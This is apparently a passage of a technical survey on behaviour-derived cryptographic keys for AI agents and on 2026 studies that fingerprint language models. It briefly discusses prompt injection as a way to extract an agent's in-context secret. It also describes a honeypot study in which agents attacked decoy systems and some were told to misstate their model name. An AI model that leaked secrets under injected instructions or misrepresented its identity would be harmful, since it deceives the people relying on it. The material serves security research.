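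Xavier Boyen raised the problem of repeated enrolment in 2004. A fuzzy extractor is reusable if its keys stay secure when an adversary sees the helper data from several enrolments of the same source. Canetti and colleagues' definition also gives the adversary every key except the one under attack, because an organisation that enrols B can't know what others do with their keys. B could avoid many repeated enrolments by giving every customer the same public key. But if B enrols again after each update, old helper data may survive in backups, and the old and new readings will be similar.

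The three-question example from the code-offset construction shows how enrolling twice can reveal more than enrolling once. B enrolled with w = 101 and stored the sketch 010, from which an adversary could infer that w was either 010 or 101. Suppose B enrols again with the reading 100, and its software picks the codeword 000, so the new sketch is 100. The XOR of the two sketches is 110. The nearest codeword is 111, which differs from 110 in the third place, so the adversary learns that B changed its third answer. If agents sometimes change that answer from 1 to 0 but never from 0 to 1, B must have changed it from 1 to 0, so its first reading was 101.

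Boyen's own constructions rule this out by assuming that the change between readings doesn't depend on the reading. Canetti and colleagues doubt that this holds for biometrics, because eyelashes, for instance, affect every scan of a person's eye. It's also doubtful for agents, which probably change their answers most often on questions where they were nearly undecided.

A leaked key may also reveal the reading. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that the standard definition doesn't require the reading to stay hidden from someone who has the key. If the source is uniformly random, a scheme can satisfy the definition and still let anyone with the key work out the reading. If such a key leaked, B would have to replace its behaviour as well as its key.

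Robustness concerns an adversary who alters the helper data. Suppose B uses the universal hashing described earlier, where the public seed selects which of B's answers determine each bit of the key. An adversary could substitute a seed that selects only B's first answer for every bit, so B's key would be all 0s or all 1s. When B next signed a challenge, the adversary could test the signature against both possible keys and learn the first answer. After 255 such rounds, the adversary would have the whole enrolled reading and could use the original helper data to compute the real key.

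A robust fuzzy extractor detects the change and refuses to return a key. *Computational Robust (Fuzzy) Extractors for CRS-Dependent Sources with Minimal Min-entropy* (Feng and Tang, 2021) cites a proof by Dodis and Wichs that robustness against an adversary with unlimited computing power requires the reading's min-entropy to exceed half its length, which means at least 128 bits for a 255-bit reading. *Robust and Reusable Fuzzy Extractors for Low-entropy Rate Randomness Sources* (Panja, Jiang and Safavi-Naini, 2024) avoids this bound by also assuming that a random part of the reading remains hard to guess even for someone who knows other parts of it. According to Canetti and colleagues, robustness is easy to achieve if we treat a cryptographic hash as a perfectly random function.

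For agents, robustness probably matters most when the helper data travels over a network, because an adversary who can rewrite files on B's disk can usually rewrite B's prompt too.

### Sources with less entropy than errors

Canetti and colleagues explain why a better error-correcting code isn't enough for some sources. Suppose a fuzzy extractor must work for every source with min-entropy m, where m is less than the logarithm of the number of strings within distance t of a point. One such source lies entirely within distance t of a single string, like the 18 changed answers above, so the adversary always gets the key. For 255-bit readings and 18 errors, the threshold is about 91 bits. Any construction that works below this threshold must use some property of the source besides its min-entropy.

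Their own construction, called sample-then-lock, is the basis of the iris systems mentioned earlier. It requires that a random selection of the reading's bits be hard to guess. Enrolment works as follows:

1. Choose a random key R.
2. Choose k positions in the reading at random and note B's answers there.
3. Hash these answers together with a fresh random number, and XOR the result with R followed by a run of zeros. Store the outcome, the positions and the random number. Canetti and colleagues call this a digital locker.
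4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times with the same R.

To recover the key, Rep takes B's new answers at the positions listed for each locker and repeats the hash and the XOR. If all k answers are unchanged, the run of zeros reappears with R next to it. If any answer has changed, the output looks random and Rep tries the next locker. Rep never reconstructs the enrolled reading, so B doesn't have to publish a sketch that would help an adversary reconstruct it. However, the scheme needs many lockers. If each answer changes independently with probability e, a given locker opens with probability (1 − e)^k, which shrinks quickly as k grows.

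The method could help in the earlier example, where 255 questions test 85 dispositions in three wordings each and the code-offset formula gave no key. Suppose the dispositions are independent and evenly split between agents. A random selection of 60 answers covers about 47 different dispositions on average, so it has about 47 bits of min-entropy. If each disposition changes 6% of the time, 10,000 lockers would let B recover its key in about 99% of attempts. However, the locker that covers the fewest dispositions would probably cover only about 39.

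In practice, attackers can exploit the weakest lockers. In 2019 Simhadri and colleagues built the first iris system of this kind, with a million lockers that took up about 100 megabytes. Two scans of the same eye differed in 32% of their bits on average, so they had to use small selections of around 43 bits. They estimated the system's strength at 32 bits and said this wasn't enough without other safeguards. *A Secure and Practical Sample-then-lock Scheme for Iris Recognition* (2022) then presented attacks that targeted the lockers with the least entropy and broke existing schemes in fewer than 2^20 attempts.

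Demarest and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a mistake in the original security proof, which assumed that every selection had the average entropy. Since all the lockers contain the same key, an adversary will attack the easiest one. One of their own sets of selections had an average entropy of 66 bits and a minimum of 52. Their improved system chooses stable bits more often than unstable ones, so it can use larger selections without rejecting more genuine users.

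Shukla and colleagues extended this approach to reach the 105 bits mentioned earlier, which is the best evidence that a noisy source can yield a strong key. The result still depends on an estimate of the irises' min-entropy. Simhadri and colleagues explain that the number of samples needed for a provably accurate estimate grows exponentially with the entropy. Researchers instead measure the distances between different irises, find the series of independent coin flips that would give a similar spread, and assume that the irises have the same entropy as the flips.

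### Running a copy of the agent

Anyone who has an agent's files and access to its model can run a second copy, a weakness that an eye doesn't share, since even complete knowledge of how an eye developed isn't enough to grow another like it. The work on fuzzy extractors described so far doesn't deal with AI agents, so the following limit is a deduction from the definition of Rep, not a published theorem.

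Let S be B's private configuration. Each reading depends on S, on public factors such as the model and the questions, and on the random sampling of the model's output, which is new each time. For the scheme to be usable, Rep must return the key from a fresh reading in all but a small fraction r of attempts, the false reject rate.

Now suppose an adversary guesses S correctly. It sets up a copy of B, asks the copy the questions and gives the answers to Rep with the public helper data. The copy's answers follow the same probability distribution as B's, so Rep returns the key just as often as it does for B. An adversary who tries the likeliest value of S therefore has a chance of success of at least

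(1 − r) × 2^(−H_min(S))

The scheme's security is then at most H_min(S) + log₂(1/(1 − r)) bits. With a false reject rate r of 8%, the second term adds only 0.12 bits. If the adversary knows S, then H_min(S) is zero and the scheme has practically no security.

The argument holds for any number of questions and any way of encoding the answers. It also holds for sample-then-lock and other constructions that assume the adversary has limited computing power, because the adversary only has to run the same software as B. Keeping the questions secret doesn't avoid the limit, since B would have to store them and they would become part of S. A also can't stop the attack by limiting failed attempts. The adversary can check each guess on its own machine by testing whether the recovered key matches B's public key.

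If B's configuration is one of N public configurations, all equally likely, the security is at most about log₂ N bits. A directory of 1,000 published agents gives about 10 bits, and a million gives about 20. Reaching the 112 bits that NIST asks for would take about 5 × 10^33 different configurations. If some configurations are more popular than others, the limit is lower. At a hundredth of a cent per answer, an adversary could ask each of a million public agents 200 questions for $20,000, then reuse the results against any other agent that enrolled with the same questions.

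Simhadri and colleagues point out that 33 bits are enough to single out anyone alive today, so the estimate of 249 bits for the iris must refer to the randomness in the formation of a new iris. An adversary with scans of every eye on Earth would have to try only a few billion of them. No adversary has such a collection, but a public directory of agents would provide the equivalent for agents.

This limit can be hard to notice because readings of an agent may contain a lot of randomness that doesn't identify it. Suppose B's configuration is entirely public, and B gives its usual answer to each of 200 questions 94% of the time. The random variation in its answers gives the reading about 18 bits of min-entropy and 65 bits of Shannon entropy. This entropy doesn't protect the key, because B can't reproduce the variation either, and Rep has to recover the key despite it. Similarly, if an agent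 writes a random 20-digit number, it is no more likely to write the same number next month than an adversary is to guess it.

B's owner could make the randomness repeatable by fixing the seed of the model's random-number generator, but the adversary can use the seed too if it is public, and a secret seed is a stored key.

Estimates of entropy can easily include noise as well as the features that identify a source. Simhadri and colleagues obtained 311 bits for their iris readings, more than Daugman's 249, and warn that such figures include both. To find out how much of an agent's entropy is useful, one would have to compare repeated readings of the same configuration with readings of different configurations.

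### When the private configuration is large

One objection is that S need not come from a short public list. An agent may have unpublished weights or a memory of months of correspondence. Either could have far more than 112 bits of min-entropy, and the limit set by copying would then be too high to matter.

A large configuration S doesn't guarantee a strong key, because the adversary can use any configuration whose answers fall within distance t of B's. If B's memory contains 10,000 messages but only B's general attitude to discounts affects its answers, the adversary needs to guess just that attitude. The fuzzy min-entropy of the reading may therefore be much lower than the min-entropy of S.

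If S really is large and secret, B could more simply hash the files that make up S and use the result as its key. The files don't change from one reading to the next, so there would be no noise, no false rejects and no need for a sketch. B could also add a random 128-bit string to its configuration and use that as an ordinary stored key. Neither key is safe from a thief who copies the files, but a key derived from behaviour is little safer.

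Behaviour has two possible advantages over a hash. One is that it may survive small edits. Correcting a comma in the prompt changes the hash completely but may not change a single answer. However, the adversary doesn't have to guess any detail that B's owner can change without losing the key, so raising t to tolerate larger edits can only lower the fuzzy min-entropy or leave it the same. B's owner could also cope with edits without using behaviour, by hashing only the parts of the configuration that never change or by applying a fuzzy extractor for edit distance directly to the text of the prompt. The random 128-bit string would survive any edit that didn't change it.

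The other advantage is that behaviour ties the key to a working agent. A hash shows that certain files exist, but not that they are controlling the agent. If someone has replaced B's model or rewritten its instructions, B may no longer recover a key that depends on its behaviour, and its owner will notice that something is wrong. A benefits much less, because once anyone has recovered the key, a script can sign with it, so a valid signature wouldn't show A that B was working normally now.

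Behaviour may be more useful when B's owner has no files to hash. For example, a company might rent a model that a provider trained for it but never released the weights for. The company could still derive a key from the model's answers, but so could anyone else with access to the model. Security would therefore depend on the password or token that controls access.

A designer could also combine behaviour with a stored secret. Simhadri and colleagues recommend adding a password to their iris system, and Demarest and colleagues estimate that the password would add about 22 bits. An agent can store a much longer secret than a person can remember. If B's key depended on both its behaviour and a random 128-bit string, a thief would have to copy the string and also reproduce the behaviour.

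## Prototypes that lock a key with software behaviour

At Visa Research, Christodorescu, Shirvanian and Zawoad built a working system that ties a key to the behaviour of ordinary software. *Privacy-Preserving Application-to-Application Authentication Using Dynamic Runtime Behaviors* (2022) describes the system, called BAAFE (Behavioral Application Authentication using Fuzzy Extractors). Business programs often log in to one another, for example when a web application queries a database, and each usually keeps a password or key on its own machine. BAAFE hides the key and releases it only if the program has recently behaved as it did at enrolment.

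The results show how a fuzzy extractor performs on software that changes from week to week and that anyone can copy. None of the programs tested was an AI agent, so the results can't show how distinctive an agent's behaviour is.

### How BAAFE works

Sensors outside the application, such as firewalls and intrusion-detection systems, record what it does on the network. At enrolment, the server that the application will use generates a key and sends it to a separate fuzzy extractor service, which locks the key in a fuzzy vault. The vault's polynomial encodes the key, and its genuine points come from the application's recorded behaviour. The service then erases the key and gives the vault to the application to store.

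To log in, the application sends its name and the vault to the server, which passes both to the service. The service gets the application's recent behaviour from the sensors, never from the application. For each measured value, it picks the nearest point in the vault if that point is within a fixed threshold, then tries to rebuild the polynomial from different combinations of the chosen points. Rebuilding a polynomial of degree d takes d + 1 genuine points, so a higher degree requires more of the behaviour to match.

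Christodorescu and colleagues tested BAAFE on ten applications in their company's network, including antivirus software, an automation engine and a malware sandbox. They collected 14 attributes of each, such as the number of different web addresses it contacted, the bytes it sent and the connections the firewall refused. For every attribute they calculated the mean, standard deviation, median and 75th percentile over 15 days, which gave 56 features. Some features run into the millions and others stay below ten, so BAAFE scales them to a common range. It then encodes them with two random matrices that it generates for each application.

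### The error rates

The abstract reports a false accept rate of 0%, an average false reject rate of 14% and a login time of about 51 milliseconds. The two error rates come from different tests, and they probably do not hold at the same setting.

To measure false accepts, the researchers enrolled Application 1 and had the other nine try to log in under its name. At degree 8 all nine got in, because each had at least 9 features close to Application 1's. The false-accept rate reached zero at degree 40, which requires 41 of the 56 features to match. The researchers repeated the test with Applications 2 and 3. For each of these, the ten applications included a second deployment, which was the same software doing the same job in a different environment. The second deployment still got in at degrees 24, 32 and 40, and was rejected only at degree 48, which requires 49 matching features.

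The false-reject test gave each application 15 attempts, moving the 15-day window forward one day each time. The 14% average over ten applications corresponds to 21 failures in 150 attempts. The paper doesn't give the degree used for this average, though its default is 32. Raising the degree from 32 to 40 increased one application's failures from 1 to 6 in 15 attempts, and another's from 0 to 1. So if the 14% is for degree 32, the average at degree 40 must be at least 18%. If it is for degree 40, the headline rates do hold at the same degree for Application 1, but the second deployments of Applications 2 and 3 are still accepted.

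The choice of threshold supports the same conclusion. Christodorescu and colleagues set it where the curves for false accepts and false rejects cross at degree 32. The two rates are equal there, so the false accept rate could be zero only if the false reject rate were zero too.

Nine impostors are also too few to show much about security. If a random impostor had a one in four chance of getting in, all nine would still fail about 8% of the time. None of them was trying to imitate Application 1.

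The second deployments are the most informative part of the experiment for AI agents. They weren't trying to impersonate anyone either, but they came much closer than unrelated software did. Two companies running the same purchasing agent with similar instructions would be in a similar position. BAAFE could tell the two deployments apart only at a degree that allows 7 mismatches in 56, and raising the degree had already made it falsely reject some applications more often.

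### Re-enrolment

Two applications had high false reject rates even at the lower degrees. When the researchers re-enrolled one of them every five days, its false rejects fell to zero. Part of the improvement may come from overlap between the readings. Each reading summarises 15 days, so one taken up to five days after enrolment shares at least ten of those days with the enrolled reading.

Frequent re-enrolment adds risk, because BAAFE assumes that no attacker is present during enrolment. An application that re-enrols every five days must meet that assumption 73 times a year. Each re-enrolment also leaves an old vault behind, and the security analysis covers only one stolen vault. If the encoding matrices stay the same, the genuine points will fall in nearly the same places in every vault, while the fresh chaff will not. Someone with several old vaults could then probably pick out the genuine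 points.

Visa's patent application, *Dynamic Privacy-Preserving Application Authentication* (2023), describes automatic re-enrolment. The service treats logins that needed several attempts to rebuild the key as a sign of drift and enrols the application again. This would save work, but an attacker who controlled the application might be able to change its behaviour gradually while the system adapted. The patent application also describes making each enrolment depend on the previous one, starting from a secret value that the service stores. It mentions false reject rates of 7% or even 0%, depending on the degree, which are closer to the paper's results for individual applications than to its average.

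One advantage of a behavioural profile over a fingerprint is that its owner can change it, which makes it revocable. Islam and Safavi-Naini (2020) made this point in *Fuzzy Vault for Behavioral Authentication System* about vaults that people lock with their own behaviour. An agent's owner could likewise edit its prompt after a leak and enrol again.

### What it would take to open the vault

Christodorescu and colleagues estimate that trying every combination of points in a vault with degree 32 and 200 chaff points would take 1.51 × 10^73 years on a laptop. This figure doesn't follow from their formula. The vault contains 256 points, and there are about 4 × 10^41 ways to choose 33 of them. The laptop completes an entire login in 51 milliseconds, but the estimate implies that it would need about 4 × 10^31 years to try each combination.

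The formula also counts only one choice of 33 points as correct, when any 33 of the 56 genuine points will work. There are about 3 × 10^15 such choices, so an attacker who picked points at random would need about 10^26 attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, this would still take about 4 × 10^15 years.

However, this calculation measures how well the chaff hides the points from someone who knows nothing about the application, not the min-entropy of the behaviour. An attacker who can guess roughly how the application behaves will pick the points near the values they expect. The second deployments of Applications 2 and 3 opened the vaults at degree 32 with their ordinary behaviour, and at degree 8 every application's behaviour opened them. An estimate of security would have to start from how well an informed attacker could predict the 56 features, and ten applications are too few to measure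 that.

The paper also contradicts itself about what a thief could do with a stolen vault. In the enrolment protocol, the vault includes a hash of the key. But according to the security analysis, the vault contains nothing that an attacker could use to check a candidate key, so the attacker would have to try each candidate on the server. With the hash, an attacker can check candidates on its own machine, where the server can't limit the number of attempts.

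Leaving out the hash wouldn't solve this, because an attacker can also recognise the right polynomial by counting the points on it. All 56 genuine points lie on one polynomial of degree 32, and any 33 of them determine it. A wrong polynomial passes through the 33 points used to build it but will hardly ever pass through several more, because the encoded values have 16 bits and a chance match at any one point is therefore rare. Hiding the true polynomial among false ones would take far more than 200 chaff points.

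The encoding has a similar problem. One design goal is that observing the application's behaviour shouldn't reveal the key. According to the analysis, observed behaviour is useless without the encoding, which stays inside the trusted service. But in the description of the encoding, the vault stores the two matrices, and under the threat model the attacker can read both the vault and the sensors' measurements. Such an attacker could estimate the scaling, encode the observed behaviour and unlock the vault as the service does. Keeping the matrices inside the service would prevent this, but they would then be a stored secret.

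### Trusting the sensors

Christodorescu and colleagues acknowledge that software is easy to copy and that much of its behaviour can't count as secret, so they control where the behaviour comes from. The service accepts readings only from trusted sensors, and each reading comes with a compute location, which identifies the machine, virtual machine or container running the application. The network keeps a list of which applications may run where. A thief with a perfect recording of the application's behaviour can't feed it to the service, and a copy of the application on the thief's own computer runs in a location the list doesn't allow.

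If the sensors and locations are trustworthy, this works even when the behaviour is completely public. It also avoids the limit that copying places on ordinary fuzzy extractors, because the adversary can no longer run a copy and submit its output. But the protection comes from the sensors and the list of locations. The service could just as well compare the behaviour with a stored profile and tell the server "yes" or "no". It instead sends the server a hash of the key, but the vault also contains that hash, so the server can rely on it only because it trusts the channel from the service.

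The vault is still useful because servers can go on checking credentials as they do now, and the application doesn't reveal its behaviour to another company's server.

An attacker who takes over the application in its proper location can log in as long as the application keeps behaving normally. The paper counts this as a success, since the system is meant to admit an application that behaves correctly. It also claims that logins will fail if a takeover changes the behaviour. This could take a while, because the statistics cover 15 days. One unusual day barely moves the median, although a large burst of traffic would shift the mean and the standard deviation. An agent needs only a few minutes to pay a fraudulent invoice, so it could do so before logins start to fail.

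The main difficulty for A and B is that the sensors would have to be in the supplier's network. A would need to trust whoever runs them, and that party could instead sign a statement that B is running and behaving normally. BAAFE looks more useful inside a single company that wants to check its own agents, because the company can observe them directly and already controls where they run.

### Behavioral Commitment Identity

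*BCI* (2026), a preprint from the company Manomite, applies the idea to AI agents. Behavioral Commitment Identity uses a fuzzy commitment, in which a noisy reading hides a random codeword, to derive an agent's identity from its patterns of behaviour. It is meant for agents that carry out financial transactions on several servers, and Manomite claims it can verify them without stored credentials.

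The second part of the design is a "Memory Secret", which the owner places in the agent's context, the text that the model reads at each step. When another party sends a challenge, the agent answers with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it has the secret without revealing it. According to the preprint, the two mechanisms together make an identity unforgeable and portable and remove the need for anyone to hold a credential for the agent.

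It's hard to see how the Memory Secret differs from a stored credential. The owner generates it, the agent has to keep it, and a thief could use it. If it is long and random, it protects the agent about as well as an ordinary key, whether or not the agent's behaviour is distinctive. If it is short or leaks, security depends on the behaviour, which adds little protection when the agent's configuration is public.

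In principle, a thief needs both the secret and the behaviour. But both are in nearly the same place, so anyone who can read the agent's whole context gets the secret and most of what it takes to run a copy. The behaviour helps mainly against someone who obtains only the secret, for instance by tricking the agent into repeating it. In that case, it adds at most the fuzzy min-entropy of the reading.

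A secret kept in the context is also exposed to prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that an agent reads. If B runs on a rented model, the secret goes to the model's provider with every request. The secret may also be lost when the harness condenses the agent's memory. A language model would normally leave the arithmetic of a zero-knowledge proof to a program, so the secret would have to pass through the harness as well. Ganesan's hardware-held key avoids these problems because the agent can't read it.

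The framework's designers were evidently aware of prompt injection, since three of the ten works in the preprint's reference list deal with defences against it. According to the abstract, the preprint contains a full mathematical specification, pseudocode, an open account of known weaknesses and an invitation to improve the framework. The abstract mentions no experiment, so there is no error rate for agents that could be compared with BAAFE's, and the claim that behaviour contributes to security rests on an assumption about how distinctive and repeatable that behaviour is.

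### Registering an exact hash

A simpler proposal leaves out the error correction. *AI Agent Identity Verification via Blockchain Fingerprints*, which a software developer posted on an Ethereum forum in November 2025, describes a public registry of agents on a blockchain. An agent's provider runs a standard set of tests, such as reasoning problems and ethical dilemmas, hashes the structure, tone and reasoning style of the answers, and publishes the hash. To verify the agent later, someone repeats the tests and uses the registry to check whether the new hash is identical to the old one. The developer has deployed the registry on a test network, but the tests don't exist yet.

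The hashing is a serious obstacle. If B gives its usual answer to each of 200 questions 94% of the time, it will repeat all 200 about once in 240,000 attempts. Recording only broad categories, such as whether the tone is formal, could make the reading more stable. But ten traits with four categories each give at most 20 bits, and an adversary could hash all million or so combinations to find the match. An answer near the border between two categories would also still change the hash sometimes.

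The registry is also supposed to track drift by recording the time of every update. This shows how often a provider registered a new hash. Similar answers don't have similar hashes, so comparing the hashes can't show how much the behaviour changed.

A has to run the tests itself, because if it let B submit the hash, an impostor could copy the registered value from the blockchain. Even when A runs the tests, a match shows only that the agent answers like the registered one. Registering or updating an entry requires control of a particular blockchain wallet, and that control depends on a private key.

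### Behaviour as one factor among several

A noisy source could also supply just part of a key. *Wrangling Entropy* (Roberts, Nair and Song, 2025) presents MFKDF2, a method that derives one key from several things a person has or knows, such as a password, a one-time code and a hardware token. It can also include factors that need a fuzzy extractor, such as typing rhythm and mouse movements. The method keeps some public data, which works much like helper data, and turns each factor into a fixed value before combining them.

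This prevents an attacker from testing the factors one at a time. Suppose one factor has 22 bits of min-entropy and another has 10. Guessing them separately would take about four million guesses for the first and a thousand for the second, while guessing both at once would take about four billion.

If an agent has a random 128-bit string on its disk, another 10 bits from behaviour make no practical difference unless the string leaks, and then only those 10 bits remain. Combining a stored secret with behaviour also works better for people than for agents, because a person's factors are in different places. Stealing someone's hardware token doesn't give the thief that person's way of typing, but copying an agent's disk may well give the thief both factors.

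The history of MFKDF2 shows why re-enrolling an agent often can be risky. Nair and Song published the original method in 2023 with a proof that covered a single use. In 2024 Scarlata, Backendal and Haller showed that it leaked information when used repeatedly. One problem was that some updates hid the same secret value under a new mask, so an attacker could compare the two versions. An attacker could also alter the public data to trick a user into accepting a weaker policy, such as one requiring fewer factors. Roberts and colleagues designed MFKDF2 for an adversary who can watch and change the public data over many uses, and they prove it secure in that setting. BAAFE's analysis has nothing comparable for repeated enrolment.

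### Deriving the behaviour from the key

Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, generated an agent's neural network from a private key, rather than deriving a key from the agent's behaviour. The network has only 416 weights, and a fixed function computes all of them from the key. When the agent starts, it publishes a hash of the weights on a test version of the Solana blockchain, with a zero-knowledge proof that the weights came from the key. At every later step the blockchain checks that the agent is still using those weights and that it has signed the step.

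The agent ran for 2.36 days, with two interruptions on the host computer, and the blockchain rejected none of its steps. When Suzuki substituted different weights, the blockchain rejected them. He also found that agents with different keys behaved more and more differently, while two agents with the same key stayed identical.

This behaviour satisfies all three conditions for a key. It is hard to guess and hidden because the private key is, and it is stable because the weights never change. But B would have to store the private key, and anyone who stole it could make an exact copy of the agent, as the two identical agents demonstrate. The method also doesn't extend to language models, because it produces pseudorandom weights and a language model gets its abilities from training. The blockchain adds evidence that the key's holder is running the network it committed to, which a signature alone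 wouldn't provide.

### Keeping the key and the behaviour apart

Two designs mentioned earlier use noisy readings without relying on an agent's behaviour being secret. In *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority*, the user's biometric locks the agent's identifier and the limits of its authority into a sketch, which the agent carries as a token. The service that checks the token needs the user's biometric data to open it. Someone who copies all the agent's files gets the token but not the biometric, whereas a thief could reach the noisy source if it were the agent itself.

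Ramil and colleagues do use the agent's own behaviour, but only to detect changes. Their framework records attributes such as the agent's refusal rate, average trade size and 95th-percentile response time. It measures them over a period such as 30 days and sets a separate tolerance for each. If an agent's documentation lists a response time under 200 milliseconds and the measured figure is 220, the system flags the difference. Someone then has to find out whether the cause is drift, a busy server or a malicious change to the model.

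The proof that an impostor can't pass relies on the secrecy of the agent's conventional private key, so even an adversary who imitates the agent perfectly can't pass without it. The owner can also set generous tolerances to avoid false alarms without making the key easier to guess.

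## Experiments that tell models and agents apart

The prototypes don't establish how distinctive an AI agent's behaviour is. Seven papers from 2026 have measured this, though mostly to identify the model inside an agent rather than the configured agent itself. Some researchers wanted to catch companies that sell access to one model but serve another. Others wanted to show that a website, or the target of a cyberattack, could work out which model was visiting or attacking it.

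### One-word answers from 165 models

The simplest method, from *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026), relies on language models being bad at choosing randomly. When Bruckner asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times.

He wrote ten such requests, or "probes", for things like a random letter, a random city, a coin flip or a favourite colour. Each exists in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which makes 40 questions. He put every question to every model 30 times (15 times for the most expensive models) and recorded how often each answer came up. A model's fingerprint is the resulting set of 40 distributions.

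To compare two fingerprints, he used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions P and Q it is

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

where H is the Shannon entropy in bits and (P + Q)/2 is the average of the two distributions. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

Suppose a model answers 42 in 80% of cases and 37 in the rest. In a later sample, it answers 42 in 70% and 37 in 30%. The divergence between the two samples is about 0.01. A different model answers 47 in 80% of cases and 42 in 20%, and its divergence from the first sample is about 0.64. Bruckner averages the divergence over all the questions and accepts a claimed identity if the average is no higher than a chosen threshold.

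He ran the test through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies that host models. It took 326,047 requests and cost $34.44. For the genuine trials, he split each model's answers into two halves and compared the halves. For the impostor trials, he compared half of one model's answers with half of another's, which gave 27,060 comparisons. The median distance was 0.14 between halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between different models.

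The equal error rate was 7.3% with all 40 questions. At that threshold, about 12 of the 165 genuine trials fail and almost 2,000 impostor trials succeed. With only eight questions and 15 answers to each (about 120 requests), the equal error rate was 10.6%.

These trials made it easy for the genuine models to pass, because the two halves came from alternate repetitions of the same questions with the same system prompt. The halves therefore contain almost none of the variation that an agent would show after an update or a change of host.

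### When the name and the behaviour disagree

Some of Bruckner's errors may reflect real similarities between models rather than flaws in the method. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own proprietary model, was 0.141 away from an open-weight Qwen model that anyone can download, about the typical distance between two halves of one model's answers. Bruckner reports this as a statistical similarity and makes no claim about the cause. If a system used this fingerprint to authenticate Palmyra X5, an impostor could get in by running that Qwen model.

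Conversely, hosts that should have been serving the same model sometimes looked like different models. For 31 of the models, OpenRouter had two or more hosts with enough data to compare, which gave 34 pairs of hosts. The median distance within a pair was 0.227, and ten pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models.

The distances for these ten pairs exceeded only the 5th percentile of distances between distinct models. Bruckner overstates this result by saying that the ten differ more than two distinct models typically do, since the typical distance between distinct models was 0.46. The result is still bad for authentication, because a threshold that let in 5% of impostors would reject 10 of the 34 genuine pairs, or 29%. The most extreme pair, two hosts of a small Llama model, was 0.716 apart.

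The cause may be innocent, such as one host compressing the model to save memory or running a newer version of the weights. But B's owner might then lose the key just by moving B to a cheaper host, even if both hosts advertised the same model.

### Identifying the model inside an agent

An observer sees an agent's model only through its harness. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model can still be identified from the agent's behaviour on web pages. They gave 14 models the same harness and had them answer questions on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon. A script in each page logged clicks, scrolls, key presses and the time between them. A classifier then predicted the model from 41 measurements of each session.

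The classifier's score is F1, which combines precision and recall. When the classifier attributes sessions to a model, precision is the share of those sessions that came from that model, and recall is the share of all the model's sessions that the classifier attributed to it. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. Macro F1 is the average of the models' F1 scores, with each model counted equally.

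The paper's headline figure of 96% is the F1 for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of tasks. Macro F1 over all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the tasks, compared with about 7% for random guessing. The score also fell as the number of candidate models grew, from 97% with two to 78% with 14 on one set of Wikipedia questions.

Much of the signal came from timing, and nearly all of it depended on the setting. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran six of the models in a second harness. A classifier trained on one harness scored between 10% and 21% on the other, compared with about 17% for guessing. In another experiment, with four models, they rewrote the task prompt to prescribe a browsing procedure, and macro F1 fell from 92% to 44%. In both cases the classifier recovered once it was trained on examples from the new setting, which shows that the models still behaved differently from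 one another, though not in the same ways as before.

Coding agents gave higher scores. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* ran 24 models in three harnesses on six short programming tasks, including one in which a test contradicted the written specification. It compared the resulting logs with reference runs, and the best match was the right model in 91%, 96% or 99% of cases, depending on the harness. However, it built separate references for each harness and kept the prompts fixed, so the results don't show that a fingerprint taken in one harness would work in another.

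Multiple-choice answers seem to survive a change of harness much better. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) disguised their questions as the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. A good question has several reasonable answers. Four models all chose the lion in every trial when asked for Africa's most iconic animal, but when asked to choose any one African animal, their most common choices were the giraffe, the elephant, the zebra and the lion. Yan and colleagues also used a language model to remove options that too many models chose.

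With ten such questions, Yan and colleagues picked the right model out of 25 in 99.0% of trials. They then tried seven of the models in four harnesses, with one set of references for all of them. Accuracy was 94.1% with ten answers and 99.7% with 30. Claude Sonnet 5 in the OpenClaw harness did much worse than the other combinations and was recognised only 67.1% of the time from ten answers. OpenClaw adds a notice that external content is untrusted, which they think may have changed the model's choices.

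The difference from the browsing experiment makes sense because a harness determines which actions an agent can take and how long each one takes, but it doesn't change a list of six animals.

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of conditions than any other study. They built decoy computer systems and sent agents to attack them, using 15 models, three general-purpose harnesses and seven kinds of task, each worded five ways. Before an agent could collect the passwords it was seeking, it had to name its model in a form and write texts such as a risk assessment.

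Their method identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs on the two decoys that collected such texts. Most of this accuracy came from the form, because the agents usually gave their real model name in it. Their writing style alone identified the model in 36% to 54% of runs. When Pasquini and colleagues instructed six agents to give a false name, the form's accuracy fell from 95% to 8%, while the accuracy of the writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. Asking is unreliable even without such instructions. When Yan and colleagues asked 25 models directly what they were, only 20 of the 250 answers were correct.

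In 92% of runs, Pasquini and colleagues also identified which of four candidate harnesses the agent was using. They looked at how the harness masked passwords before showing them to the model, when it timed out a slow command, and whether it ran several commands at once. These behaviours come from the harness's code and can help an investigator, but all agents that use the same harness share them.

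### Fingerprints that ignore the prompt

Two of the studies tried to keep the agent's configuration out of the fingerprint. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offered models several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to send an email, and recorded which one each model picked. It used 20 situations and repeated each one 50 times. To decide whether two sets of choices came from the same model, it pooled them, reshuffled them 1,000 times and measured how large a difference arose by chance. It declared the models different if the real difference was larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

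The test separated all 630 pairs among 36 models. With nine OpenAI models added, it separated all 990 pairs among 45, and it never rejected a model compared with itself. When Wang and colleagues then added system prompts like those that hosting companies insert, their test wrongly reported a different model in 7% of cases. Two older tests, which look at the text a model writes, did so in 67% and 53%.

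*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether one model descends from another, since companies often adapt an existing model by training it further. It uses multiple-choice questions to which the original model reliably gives a wrong answer that unrelated models rarely give. In one illustration with 40 such questions, an adapted version of a Qwen model gave the original's answer to 39, and an unrelated model gave it to 10.

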